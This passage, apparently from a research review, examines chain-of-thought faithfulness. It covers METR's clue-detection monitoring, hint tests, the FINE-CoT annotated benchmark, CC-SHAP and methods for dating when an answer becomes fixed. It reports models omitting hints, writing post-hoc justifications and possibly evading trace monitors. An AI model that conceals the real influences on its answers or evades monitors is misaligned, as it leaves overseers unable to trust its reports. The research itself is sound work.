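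The choice of judge matters much less here, because deciding whether a response supports yes or no is much easier than deciding whether it admits to an influence. When Arcuschin and colleagues replaced the model that read the responses with a stronger one, the two models agreed on 99.3 per cent of responses, and the rates changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The cause of the contradictions is harder to identify. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model often has an implicit leaning towards yes or no for a type of question and then writes a justification for it. They acknowledge that the wording of the question may instead affect which facts the model recalls. If the model recalls a release date of 1994 under one wording and 1997 under the other, each trace may accurately report the date the model used. The model would then be inconsistent without either trace being unfaithful.

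Such a change in the stated facts is one of the most common patterns in the flagged pairs. The researchers reply that the changes are too systematic to be variation in recall, and that probes could partly detect the leaning in the model's activations before the reasoning began. Their river example is also hard to explain by recall, because both traces contain the same facts and only the standard of comparison changes. The evidence for post-hoc justification is therefore good in some pairs and suggestive in others. Arcuschin and colleagues call it preliminary, and they apply the verdict to a pair of questions, not to any of the 20 traces behind it.

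### Detecting a clue that the trace does not mention

METR accepts that models often fail to mention simple clues, but denies that this makes their traces useless for monitoring. It argues that a model has little need to write about a clue it can use easily, but probably has to plan sabotage in writing, which is close to Korbak and colleagues' point about necessity.

To test this, METR collected 199 difficult mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are hard for a model to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer would almost certainly come from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps. One was a record of a change to a computer program, in which the answer was the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude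 Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B.

METR also relaxed the standard for faithfulness. A trace passed if the model either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In 21,272 traces with clues that were too complex to use without written reasoning, the researchers found only three that plausibly failed. The number is this low largely because of the relaxed standard. When a trace had to mention the clue to pass, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

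For monitoring, it matters more that OpenAI's o3 model could detect the use of a clue without seeing the clue. METR gave o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. It correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the responses that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It caught about 99 per cent even when the clues were so simple that the model needed no written reasoning to use them. A trace can evidently reveal that a model used a clue without mentioning the clue, for instance when the model makes no progress on a problem and then produces the right number.

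That contrast may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. The responses that used a clue were all to problems too hard for the model, while those without one were all to problems it could solve. METR points out that the two groups also had different prompts. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. That prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more often.

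If one response in 100 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 such cases in 10,000 responses. It would also wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

METR's conclusion is more limited than its title might suggest, because METR expects that simple influences, such as flattery of the user or bias against a job applicant, may remain undetectable in the trace. These are the influences most like the hints in Chen and colleagues' and Young's studies. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, since models can omit a simple influence from a trace that would still reveal a complicated plan.

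### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A transformer does many computations in parallel, so any short text about them has to leave things out. In the pens example, the model may really have relied on the idea of a spare pack, even though it thought of one only because of the professor.

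They ran the hint test on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The hint was a professor's opinion, a metadata tag or black squares marking the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the traces from influenced cases did not mention the hint. They then examined the traces that omitted it in three other ways.

They first applied other faithfulness tests. When they replaced the trace with three dots, the smaller Llama model changed its answer in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases with the professor hint, though the other two models mostly did so less than 20 per cent of the time. Using Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method, they found at least one influential step in half or more of the smaller Llama's traces that the method could examine. But a trace can affect the answer without being accurate. If replacing the spare-pack argument with dots made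 the model go back to C, the test would count the argument as faithful even if the model had made it up to fit the professor's answer.

Next they sampled 128 responses per question and introduced a measure called faithful@k. If n of the responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, faithful@k is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

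Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma's score rose to almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the scores of the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rising score suggests incompleteness and a flat one suggests real unfaithfulness.

The measure can't support that distinction. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84, only because 16 draws give more chances than one. The score rises with more samples for any question on which some traces mention the hint and others do not. The higher score does show that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally sees one response, and the 90 traces that omit the hint are no more complete because another sample includes it. For the metadata and black-square hints, more samples hardly raised the score, which the authors accept as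 a sign of real unfaithfulness.

Chen and colleagues found that traces that leave out the hint are longer than those that mention it, the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of room caused the omissions. In Young's keyword study, the median trace was 4,348 tokens when neither text mentioned the hint, not far below the 4,832 tokens when both did.

Their third analysis is the most convincing. They applied causal mediation analysis, the method that Paul and colleagues had used on altered questions, to the hint. With q for the original question, q′ for the question with the hint, x and x′ for the traces written after each, and p for the probability of the hinted answer:

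direct effect = p(q′, x) − p(q, x)

indirect effect = p(q, x′) − p(q, x)

Suppose the model gives £24 a probability of 0.05 after the original pens question and its original trace. If it reads the spare-pack trace after a question that never mentions the professor, the probability might rise to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.55. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and task, although none of the traces mentioned the hint. The text of these traces therefore helped change the answer. With the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

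This shows that a trace can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. Such a trace can still be a poor explanation, since a slanted argument can be effective precisely because it hides why it is slanted. Compression is also a poor excuse for the omission in this test. A summary has to leave out minor influences, but the experimenter keeps only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer. A trace that omits such a cause is unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' completeness criterion. In the 2026 version of their paper, which adds reasoning models, Zaman and Srivastava call this a narrow notion of faithfulness, so the dispute is partly about which definition to use.

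The test covers only one influence, which the experimenter chose. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out everything else that affected its answer, and developers who train models to pass the test may get models that are good at mentioning hints. Once chance is ruled out, an unmentioned hint shows that the trace omits something that influenced the answer. It doesn't show that the steps in the trace are false or had no effect, and it doesn't show when the hint began to influence the answer.

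## Classifying a single trace as faithful or unfaithful

Classifying one trace correctly is harder than estimating the rate of faithfulness over many, because random errors partly cancel when researchers average over hundreds of traces. A user judging a single trace also normally can't rely on a planted hint, because the question they care about doesn't contain one.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, treat the task as classification. Their detector is a function of a question q and a trace x:

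f(q, x) = 1 if the trace is unfaithful, and 0 if it is faithful

The detector has to choose one of two labels, while detectors in *SIFT* can return any number from 0 to 1. The correct label depends on whether x matches R, the model's internal reasoning process. Nobody can observe R, so it isn't an input to the function, and a detector has to work from the text or from how the model responds to further queries.

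### An annotated dataset

To compare detectors, Shen and colleagues built a dataset called FINE-CoT. They took 100 questions each from LogiQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA, and 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now much less capable than the best models. The final dataset has 1,183 traces.

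Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace and looked for two causes of unfaithfulness: post-hoc reasoning and spurious reasoning chains, whose steps look coherent but have no genuine causal connection to the question or the answer. About 42 per cent of the unfaithful traces fell under the first heading and 58 per cent under the second. The annotators divided each cause into four signs:

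| Cause | Sign | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Selective explanation | The trace argues for the chosen option and neglects the others |
| Post-hoc | Opaque analysis of alternatives | The reasons for rejecting other options are missing or perfunctory |
| Post-hoc | Revised conclusions | The trace distorts earlier steps to fit the final answer |
| Post-hoc | Unsupported confidence | The model sounds sure without giving adequate grounds |
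| Spurious | Skipped steps | The trace jumps to a conclusion |
| Spurious | Unexplained reversal | The trace drops an earlier claim without a reason |
| Spurious | Weak justification | The steps have little to do with choosing an option |
| Spurious | Invalid chain | Most steps are incoherent or irrelevant |

Skipped steps were the most common sign (24 per cent), followed by selective explanation (20 per cent).

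The annotators first worked independently, recording a label, their confidence and, for unfaithful traces, the steps responsible. They then discussed every disagreement and low-confidence case, checked each other's labels, and discarded the traces on which they still disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across domains. These values are high, but Shen and colleagues calculated them after the discussions and discards, so they don't measure how often two people working separately would reach the same verdict.

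The labels relate to correct answers as follows:

| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

Shen and colleagues stress that faithfulness and correctness diverge, and the correlation between them is modest (0.29). Still, the annotators called 52 per cent of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23 per cent of those with correct answers. Models may misreport their reasoning more often when they don't know the answer, or bad reasoning may look unfaithful to a reader.

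### How detectors reach a label

Two of the eleven methods in the comparison are baselines. One guesses at random, and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

Five methods are counterfactual: inserting mistakes, removing steps, forcing an early answer, rewording the trace and shuffling the answer options. In general, a trace is suspect if the answer stays the same. Reducing such a test to one label involves choices that can reverse the verdict. In the question about Nina's pens, the model's forced answer was B after the first step and C, its final answer, after the second. A detector would therefore label the trace faithful if it cut after the first step and unfaithful if it cut after the second. The verdict also depends on how the results for individual steps are combined. In the unlearning test that Zaman and Srivastava applied to omitted hints,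 a trace passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so one influential step among twenty is enough for the trace to count as faithful.

Shen and colleagues allow paraphrases that invert or distort the meaning, so paraphrasing has a different purpose here than in Lanham and colleagues' study and is closer to inserting a mistake.

Two methods use the model's probabilities, which limited them to Llama and Qwen. Answer tracing follows the probability of the final answer a as the trace gets longer:

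Δᵢ = p(a | x₁ … xᵢ) − p(a | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

In a faithful trace, these changes should generally be increases. Information gain measures how much more predictable the trace becomes when the model is also given the question. A low value suggests that the text has little to do with the question. But the formula leaves out the answer, so it seems unlikely to catch a relevant argument that the model wrote after it chose its answer. For both methods, Shen and colleagues describe the expected pattern but not the threshold for labeling a trace faithful or unfaithful.

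The last two methods use a stronger language model to judge the trace. Step-Judge checks whether each step is logically sound, and Faithful-Judge checks whether the trace as a whole reflects the decision process of the model that wrote it.

### Scores by family, domain and model

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that the annotators also called unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags):

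F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tables below give unweighted averages of the published F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first averages over models:

| Method | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31 | 35 | 25 | 37 |
| Counterfactual edits | 39 | 42 | 34 | 41 |
| Model probabilities | 44 | 49 | 32 | 45 |
| Step-Judge | 53 | 55 | 57 | 54 |
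| Faithful-Judge | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 |

The second averages over domains:

| Method | Llama | Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Counterfactual edits | 46 | 39 | 34 | 38 |
| Model probabilities | 41 | 44 | – | – |
| Step-Judge | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| Faithful-Judge | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

The judges agree best with the annotators, and the other methods do poorly. A detector that called every trace unfaithful would score about 49 on the whole dataset, with perfect recall and a precision of 33 per cent, while the counterfactual methods average 39. Inserting mistakes scores much higher on AQuA's algebra problems, at 67 for Llama and 59 for Qwen. Shen and colleagues attribute this to tight causal chains in mathematics, where changing one step is likely to matter.

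They also conclude that the methods based on probabilities perform worst, but their scores don't support this. On Llama and Qwen, the only models where the two families of methods can be compared, both families average 42.

They also conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces, which makes unfaithfulness harder to detect, but the results do not show a general trend with capability. Faithful-Judge's F1 falls from 74 on Llama to 47 on Gemini, but the F1 of random guessing also falls, from 40 to 23, because F1 tends to be lower when there are fewer unfaithful traces to find. Kappa corrects for chance, and on LogiQA Faithful-Judge's kappa was higher for GPT-4o-mini (0.59) than for Llama (0.46) or Qwen (0.47). Gemini's was only 0.30, so its traces may really be harder to judge.

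The same adjustment matters when comparing domains. Shen and colleagues report consistently lower scores on TruthfulQA and HLE than on LogiQA and AQuA, but the averages above don't show this pattern. Faithful-Judge's lead over random guessing is smaller on TruthfulQA and HLE (23 to 27 points) than on LogiQA and AQuA (34 to 36), though, so knowledge-heavy questions seem somewhat harder for it.

### What the labels measure

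All these scores are calculated on the assumption that the annotators' labels are correct. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators couldn't observe R, but argue that unfaithful reasoning tends to leave recognisable signs in the text. They leave checking those signs against the model's internals to future work.

Some unfaithful traces probably show none of the eight signs. The model that had memorised the triangle's perimeter wrote six relevant, correct and orderly steps, so an annotator looking for the signs would find none and call the trace faithful. Conversely, a model might go straight from the two legs to the hypotenuse because it remembers the number 13. If it writes exactly that, the trace is accurate, but the annotator would see a skipped step.

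High agreement between annotators doesn't solve this problem. Two people who follow the same guide can agree every time that a trace skips a step and still both be wrong about what the model did. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) decline to use human ratings in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

One published example is debatable even as a judgement of the visible text. The TruthfulQA question is what "coma" originally stood for. The trace gives the word's origin as a Greek word for deep sleep and ends with the correct answer, that it never stood for anything. The annotators called this unfaithful because the conclusion supposedly overturned the earlier reasoning without explanation. But a word with a Greek root is not an abbreviation, so there is no obvious reversal to explain.

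The detector results give further reason for doubt. Early answering directly tests whether the model needed the rest of its trace, yet its kappa with the annotators averages only about 0.06 across the 16 combinations of model and domain. Early answering has its own weaknesses, and the annotators also looked for other kinds of unfaithfulness. But a low score on this benchmark can't show that early answering fails to detect post-hoc reasoning, because nobody has established that the annotators can detect it.

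The judges' high scores also mean less than they appear to, because the judge's prompt describes unfaithfulness in terms of the same two causes that guided the annotators. Its F1 therefore mainly measures how well a language model can apply the annotators' checklist to the same text. Step-Judge, which looks only for faulty reasoning, also agrees with the labels better on average than any counterfactual method. This suggests that the labels partly track the quality of the argument, although annotators were told that a trace with errors can be faithful.

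For unfaithful traces, FINE-CoT also marks the steps responsible. These marks show where a reader noticed a fault, not where the model settled on its answer. In one example, a model has to name an ethnic group whose members love dancing, and after considering the options it wrongly chooses the Irish. The annotators wrote that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning" and marked steps 1 to 5. If they were right, the model had its answer before step 1, so it didn't settle on it at any of the marked steps. Otherwise, it could have settled at any step. The 794 faithful traces have no marks, although the model must have arrived at an answer at some point in each of them.

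### Consistency between outputs

Tests of the model's behaviour could replace human labels. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together when an experimenter changes the input. A model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. It would look consistent, but its explanations would not describe how it reached its answers. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

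To see whether the tests agree, they ran eight of them on eleven open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. One task, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, the share of e-SNLI explanations classed as faithful ranged from 1 per cent in the test that plants suggestions to 65 per cent in the test that inserts words into the question.

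The tests can give very different results for the same model. GPT-2, the oldest model, is an example. On e-SNLI, its chains of thought passed the paraphrase and planted-suggestion tests 100 per cent of the time, and passed the early answering, filler tokens and inserted mistakes tests 0 per cent of the time. The scores differ because GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer in response to the edits, and the first two tests count an unchanged answer as a pass while the other three count it as a failure.

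Lanham and colleagues designed their tests to look for different failures, so disagreement alone doesn't discredit the tests. But it does mean that a developer can't treat one test's result as a general verdict on the trace.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't edit the input. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors, to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, from −1 to 1. Suppose the numbers 6, 3 and 40 in the pens question contribute 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the answer. If they contribute 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to the explanation, the score is about 0.91. If the explanation depends mostly on the 40, with contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score falls to about 0.49.

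CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's processing than comparing final answers does, but a model can use the same words in different ways when it answers and when it explains. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure, too, captures consistency rather than faithfulness.

### Models with known reasons

Researchers can create a partial ground truth for faithfulness by changing the facts a model has learned. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer, so both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

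They then give a metric both explanations for the same version and check which one scores higher. Over a set of such pairs,

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

A metric that produces random scores would get about 0.50. The main experiments supplied the altered facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match them. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three of the four tasks are below, with the Qwen score first in each cell:

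| Metric | Checking facts | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

The early answering and filler token metrics did well with Qwen on simple facts but worse than chance with Gemma on the same task. One reason may be that cutting the text leaves a broken sentence, and the model reacts to the odd text instead of the missing reason. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, but it never did much better than chance. No metric beat chance by a statistically significant margin on the multi-step questions.

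The fourth task used analogies between countries and their cities. CC-SHAP scored 0.94 with Gemma, but the edits seem to have failed. The explanation that matches a model's altered beliefs should be more predictable to the model than the other explanation, but on this task it was more predictable less than half the time. The high score is therefore weak evidence for CC-SHAP.

The table uses versions of the early-answering, filler, mistake and paraphrase tests that measure changes in the model's prediction scores. When Zaman and Srivastava used yes-or-no versions, early answering rated the faithful explanation higher in only 3 per cent of the fact-checking pairs for Qwen, compared with 75 per cent for the score-based version. Most of the other 97 per cent must be ties, in which both explanations get the same label, so the comparison with 0.50 is unfair to yes-or-no metrics. But constant ties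 are a serious fault in a detector that has to label one trace, because they mean it gives the true reason and the false one the same verdict.

This benchmark has a firmer basis than human labels, but it covers a narrow case. Its explanations are mostly short and differ in a fact the experimenters chose, whereas a natural trace may misreport many things at once.

### Dividing a trace's score into parts

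A label of 0 or 1 also doesn't show what is wrong with a trace. Liu and colleagues classify the model's reliance on its earlier text by whether the stated argument accounts for that reliance and whether the reliance serves the final answer.

They begin by having a language model draw a graph of the argument. For each step, the graph records a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive it. In the pens example, the multiplication 7 × £3 = £21 needs the step that says Nina must buy seven packs, but not the division before it. They then measure the model's predictions for each token of a step in three contexts: with all the earlier steps, with only the supporting steps, and with only the question. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, gives the differences:

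- D₁ compares the predictions from all earlier steps with those from the supporting steps alone
- D₂ compares the predictions from the supporting steps with those from the question alone

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Liu and colleagues also separate the steps that lead to the answer from those that don't, which they call off-path. Inefficiency is the share of the total, D₁ + D₂, that belongs to off-path steps. Here are invented values for one trace:

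| Source of influence | Steps leading to the answer, and the answer | Off-path steps |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the stated support (D₁) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| From the stated support (D₂) | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The total is 10, so unfaithfulness is 1.5/10 = 15 per cent and inefficiency is 3/10 = 30 per cent. The same calculation for a single step, or for the answer alone, gives a local unfaithfulness score.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B private information and told it not to mention this in its trace. In one condition, the information was that an expert endorsed the model's original answer. In another, it was an outline of the solution. The scores below are percentages:

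| Dataset and part scored | Ordinary prompt | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH, whole trace | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2, answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2, whole trace | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, whole trace | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

The endorsed answer raised the score for the answer but not for the trace, and the outline raised the score for the trace. This is the expected pattern if the parts locate hidden influence, but some effects are small. On MATH, the outline added 1.3 points to the whole-trace score. Using a different language model to draw the graphs changed that score by up to 1.7 points, even though the graphs agreed closely.

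Prompting had a larger effect on inefficiency. Asking the model to avoid redundant reasoning cut it from 35.6 to 17.7 per cent on MATH. Deleting the off-path steps and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations.

Neither score was consistently related to correctness. But unfaithfulness at the answer rose with uncertainty about the answer's wording in every model and dataset, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

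Liu and colleagues also trained models to improve their scores. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, their efficiency training reduced inefficiency to 10.0 per cent, compared with 16.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, without losing accuracy. Their faithfulness training left unfaithfulness at 19.7 per cent, almost the same as the 19.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. The untrained model had scored 17.3, so both faithfulness training and ordinary fine-tuning made it less faithful by this measure.

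D₁ can be high without hidden reasoning. Earlier text can help a model predict its next words just by establishing a notation or style, and the formula counts this as influence beyond the stated support. The measure also misses the most familiar kind of post-hoc reasoning. All three contexts include the question, so if a model can answer from the question alone, removing the steps barely changes its prediction of the answer. D₁ and D₂ for the answer are then both close to zero, and their ratio is little evidence of whether the model needed its trace.

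## Why a verdict on the whole response cannot say when the answer was fixed

A label such as "unfaithful", or a score such as 15 per cent, describes a complete trace. Li and colleagues object that most existing tests deliver verdicts of this kind, which show that a trace is suspect but not when the model had already fixed its answer. They offer this as an observation about earlier work and do not derive it, but the argument behind it is short:

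1. To say when the answer became fixed is to name a position in the trace, a cut k between 0 and n.
2. A response-level verdict gives the same value to traces whose answers became fixed at different positions.
3. Someone who has only the verdict therefore can't work out the position.

The first premise is true by definition, because "when" here means relative to the written text. The second premise needs an argument, and it holds for most verdicts but not quite all.

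### Many histories behind one score

Early answering on a six-step trace makes six cuts before the full trace, from k = 0 to k = 5. At each cut, the forced answer either matches the full-trace answer or differs from it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible histories. The AOC, taken as the share of mismatches, has only seven possible values, from 0/6 to 6/6.

Call the first cut from which every forced answer matches the settling point. It comes one cut after the last mismatch, or at k = 0 if there are no mismatches. Here are two invented traces:

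| Trace | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AOC | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | differs | differs | same | same | same | same | 2/6 | 2 |
| Wavering | same | same | differs | differs | same | same | 2/6 | 4 |

Fifteen of the 64 histories score 2/6. One of them settles at 2, two at 3, three at 4, four at 5 and five at 6, so we cannot work out the settling point from the score alone. A yes-or-no label discards even more information. If a detector labels a trace suspect whenever its AOC is below one half, 22 histories get that label, and they include every settling point from 0 to 6.

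The score does narrow the range of possible settling points. A trace with two mismatches can't settle before k = 2, because the mismatches occupy two cuts. The score gives the exact point at the ends of the scale, because an AOC of 0 means the forced answer matched from the start and an AOC of 1 means it never matched before the full trace. The AOC would also give the exact point if forced answers never changed after reaching the final answer. It would then equal the settling point divided by the number of steps, as it does for the steady trace.

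Forced answers do waver in practice. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of three Qwen3 models after every sentence and counted transient flips, in which the forced answer changes for at most three steps and then returns. They found about three per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. Random sampling can't explain these flips, because for these questions they recorded the model's most probable answer at each cut. A single AOC value for such a trace is therefore a poor guide to where the answer settled.

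### What averaging over traces hides

Published scores usually average over many traces, so even more histories can produce the same score. Here are three invented populations of six-step traces. In the last one, each answer forced before the full trace has an independent 50 per cent chance of matching the final answer, roughly what a model would produce by guessing at every cut on a yes-or-no question.

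| Population | Match rate, cuts 0–2 | Match rate, cuts 3–5 | Average AOC | Average settling point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half settle at 0, half at 6 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 3 |
| All settle at 3, with no earlier match | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Forced answers match at random | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | about 5 |

The AOC is the same for all three populations. The full curve separates the population that settles at 3 from the other two, but it is flat at 50 per cent for both the half-settled population and the random one. Only the individual traces separate those two. In the half-settled population, every trace either matches at all six cuts or differs at all six. In the random population, about 3 per cent of traces do, and half of the traces still have the wrong answer at the last cut before the end.

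An average settling point can also mislead. The average for the half-settled population is 3, but no trace in it settled near the middle.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) reported an AOC of 0.26 for LogiQA. If every trace had four steps, which was the average, that score would mean about one mismatch per trace. Nearly every trace might have differed at k = 0 and settled after its first sentence. Or about three quarters of the traces might have matched throughout, while the rest never matched until the end. The AOC can't distinguish these two cases, but the curves that Lanham and colleagues plotted for each trace length could.

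Extreme results are more informative. On the same assumption, ARC Easy's AOC of 0.02 means an average of 0.08 mismatches per trace, so at most 8 per cent of traces had any mismatch and at least 92 per cent matched from the start. The share of traces that have settled by a given cut also can't exceed the match rate there, because a settled trace must match. On AQuA the match rate stayed low until the last two steps, so most of those traces cannot have settled earlier. These limits give rough dates for the group, but they don't identify which traces settled late.

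### Which tests record positions

Early answering fits Li and colleagues' claim poorly, because Lanham and colleagues cut every trace after every sentence. Their raw data contain a forced answer at each position of each trace, which is enough to find every settling point. Yet in a table comparing earlier methods, Li and colleagues group the study with three that use biased prompts, planted hints or paired questions, and label its granularity "Response" and its classification "Binary". Those labels fit how researchers have used the AOC, but the AOC is a graded score, and the procedure behind it covers every step.

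The claim therefore needs dividing according to where each test loses the position:

| Test | Raw data | Main published result | What happened to the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, all cuts | A forced answer at every cut | AOC and curves by trace length | Averaging removed it |
| Early answering, model sizes | One answer without the trace and one with it | Same-answer rate | The experimenters recorded only k = 0 |
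| First matching step | The first step that yields the final answer | Match rates at 25, 50 and 75% | Averaging removed it |
| Inserted mistakes | The place of the mistake and the new answer | AOC | The position belongs to the edit |
| Planted hints | Two complete responses | Acknowledgement rate | There never was one |

Researchers can recover what averaging loses by going back to the individual traces. Scalena and colleagues, for example, use much the same truncation procedure but keep a separate curve for each trace. This isn't possible for the comparison of model sizes, because it used only the cut at k = 0. If the forced answer at that cut differs from the final one, the final answer was fixed later than k = 0. If they match, the answer may have stayed the same throughout, or changed and then changed back.

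Lobo and colleagues score single traces by the first matching step. That score is one number and still identifies a position in the trace, so the problem with the AOC is not just that it is one number. But the answer can change after the first match, so the first matching step doesn't show when the answer settled. The wavering trace scores 1/6 and the steady trace 2/6, although the wavering trace settles two steps later.

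The experimenter chooses where to insert a mistake, and the model then writes a new ending, so the resulting answer belongs to a different trace. A changed answer shows that the model could still be influenced at that point, but not when the answer in the original trace would have become fixed.

Hint tests are the clearest case for Li and colleagues. Suppose that a professor's opinion moves a model from £21 to £24 on the question about Nina's pens, and that the trace doesn't mention the professor. The model may have adopted £24 as soon as it read the question, or it may have worked out £21 internally and switched to £24 just before the last sentence. Either way, the test counts one unacknowledged switch, and no reanalysis of the hint data can separate the two cases. An experimenter could date the answer by cutting the hinted trace and forcing an answer at each step, but that evidence would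 come from the cuts and not from the hint test. If the trace does mention the professor, the mention only shows when the model wrote about the hint, which may be well after the hint took effect.

### Why an important step is not a date

Tests that delete, corrupt or unlearn single steps give a value for every position, but that value estimates how much the answer depends on the step. Li and colleagues distinguish these tests of importance from tests of timing, which are used to find the point at which the answer stops developing.

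In Zhao and colleagues' "and" and "or" cases, the importance of the steps doesn't show when the model has the answer. Within each case, the two steps are equally important when tested one at a time. In the "and" case, the answer needs both steps, so the model can't have it until it has read the later one. In the "or" case, either step is enough, so the model has the answer after the earlier one.

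An unimportant step can also come before the answer is fixed. Many traces begin by restating the question, and deleting that sentence seldom matters because the question is still in the prompt. Changing a step after the answer is fixed can still change the answer, as altering the hypotenuse did in the triangle example. A researcher who dated the answer by the last important step in such a trace would date it too late.

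### Five events that "fixed" can refer to

Keeping every position solves only part of the problem, because "fixed" has several meanings. Here is a longer invented trace for the pens question, where the options are (A) £18, (B) £20, (C) £21 and (D) £24. The last column gives the answer a probe predicts from the model's activations.

| Cut k | Last step that the model sees | Forced answer | Probe's prediction |
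|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | B | B |
| 1 | Nina needs 40 pens and a pack holds 6 | C | B |
| 2 | 40 divided by 6 is 6, remainder 4 | A | C |
| 3 | Six packs are too few, so she needs 7 | C | C |
| 4 | 7 × £3 = £21 | C | C |
| 5 | 7 packs hold 42 pens, which is enough | C | C |
| 6 | The correct answer is (C) | C | C |

Suppose also that an experimenter rewrites the last step as "The correct answer is (D)", and the model then answers D. Five events now have five different dates:

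- the answer first becomes extractable at k = 1, when forced answering first gives C
- it becomes decodable from the activations at k = 2, when the probe first predicts C
- the forced answer stops changing at k = 3
- the text states the answer at k = 4, where £21 first appears
- later edits can no longer alter the answer at k = 6, when there are no more steps to edit

The AOC of this trace is again 2/6. None of the five events means that the answer has become inevitable, although Lanham and colleagues describe post-hoc reasoning as text produced after the conclusion was "already inevitable". *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why inevitability is the wrong test. If a model always writes its most probable next token, restarting it from any point in its own trace reproduces the ending. By that standard, every answer is fixed once the model reads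 the question, even one that takes fifty lines of arithmetic to reach. Forced answering avoids this problem because it interrupts the trace.

#### Extractable and stable

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model on arithmetic problems with numbers of different lengths. The models were often correct when they had to answer straight from the prompt, but less accurate when they answered partway through a trace. Stable correct answers mostly came near the end of the trace. The paper concludes that a diagnostic could detect information about the answer early on, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had already settled on it.

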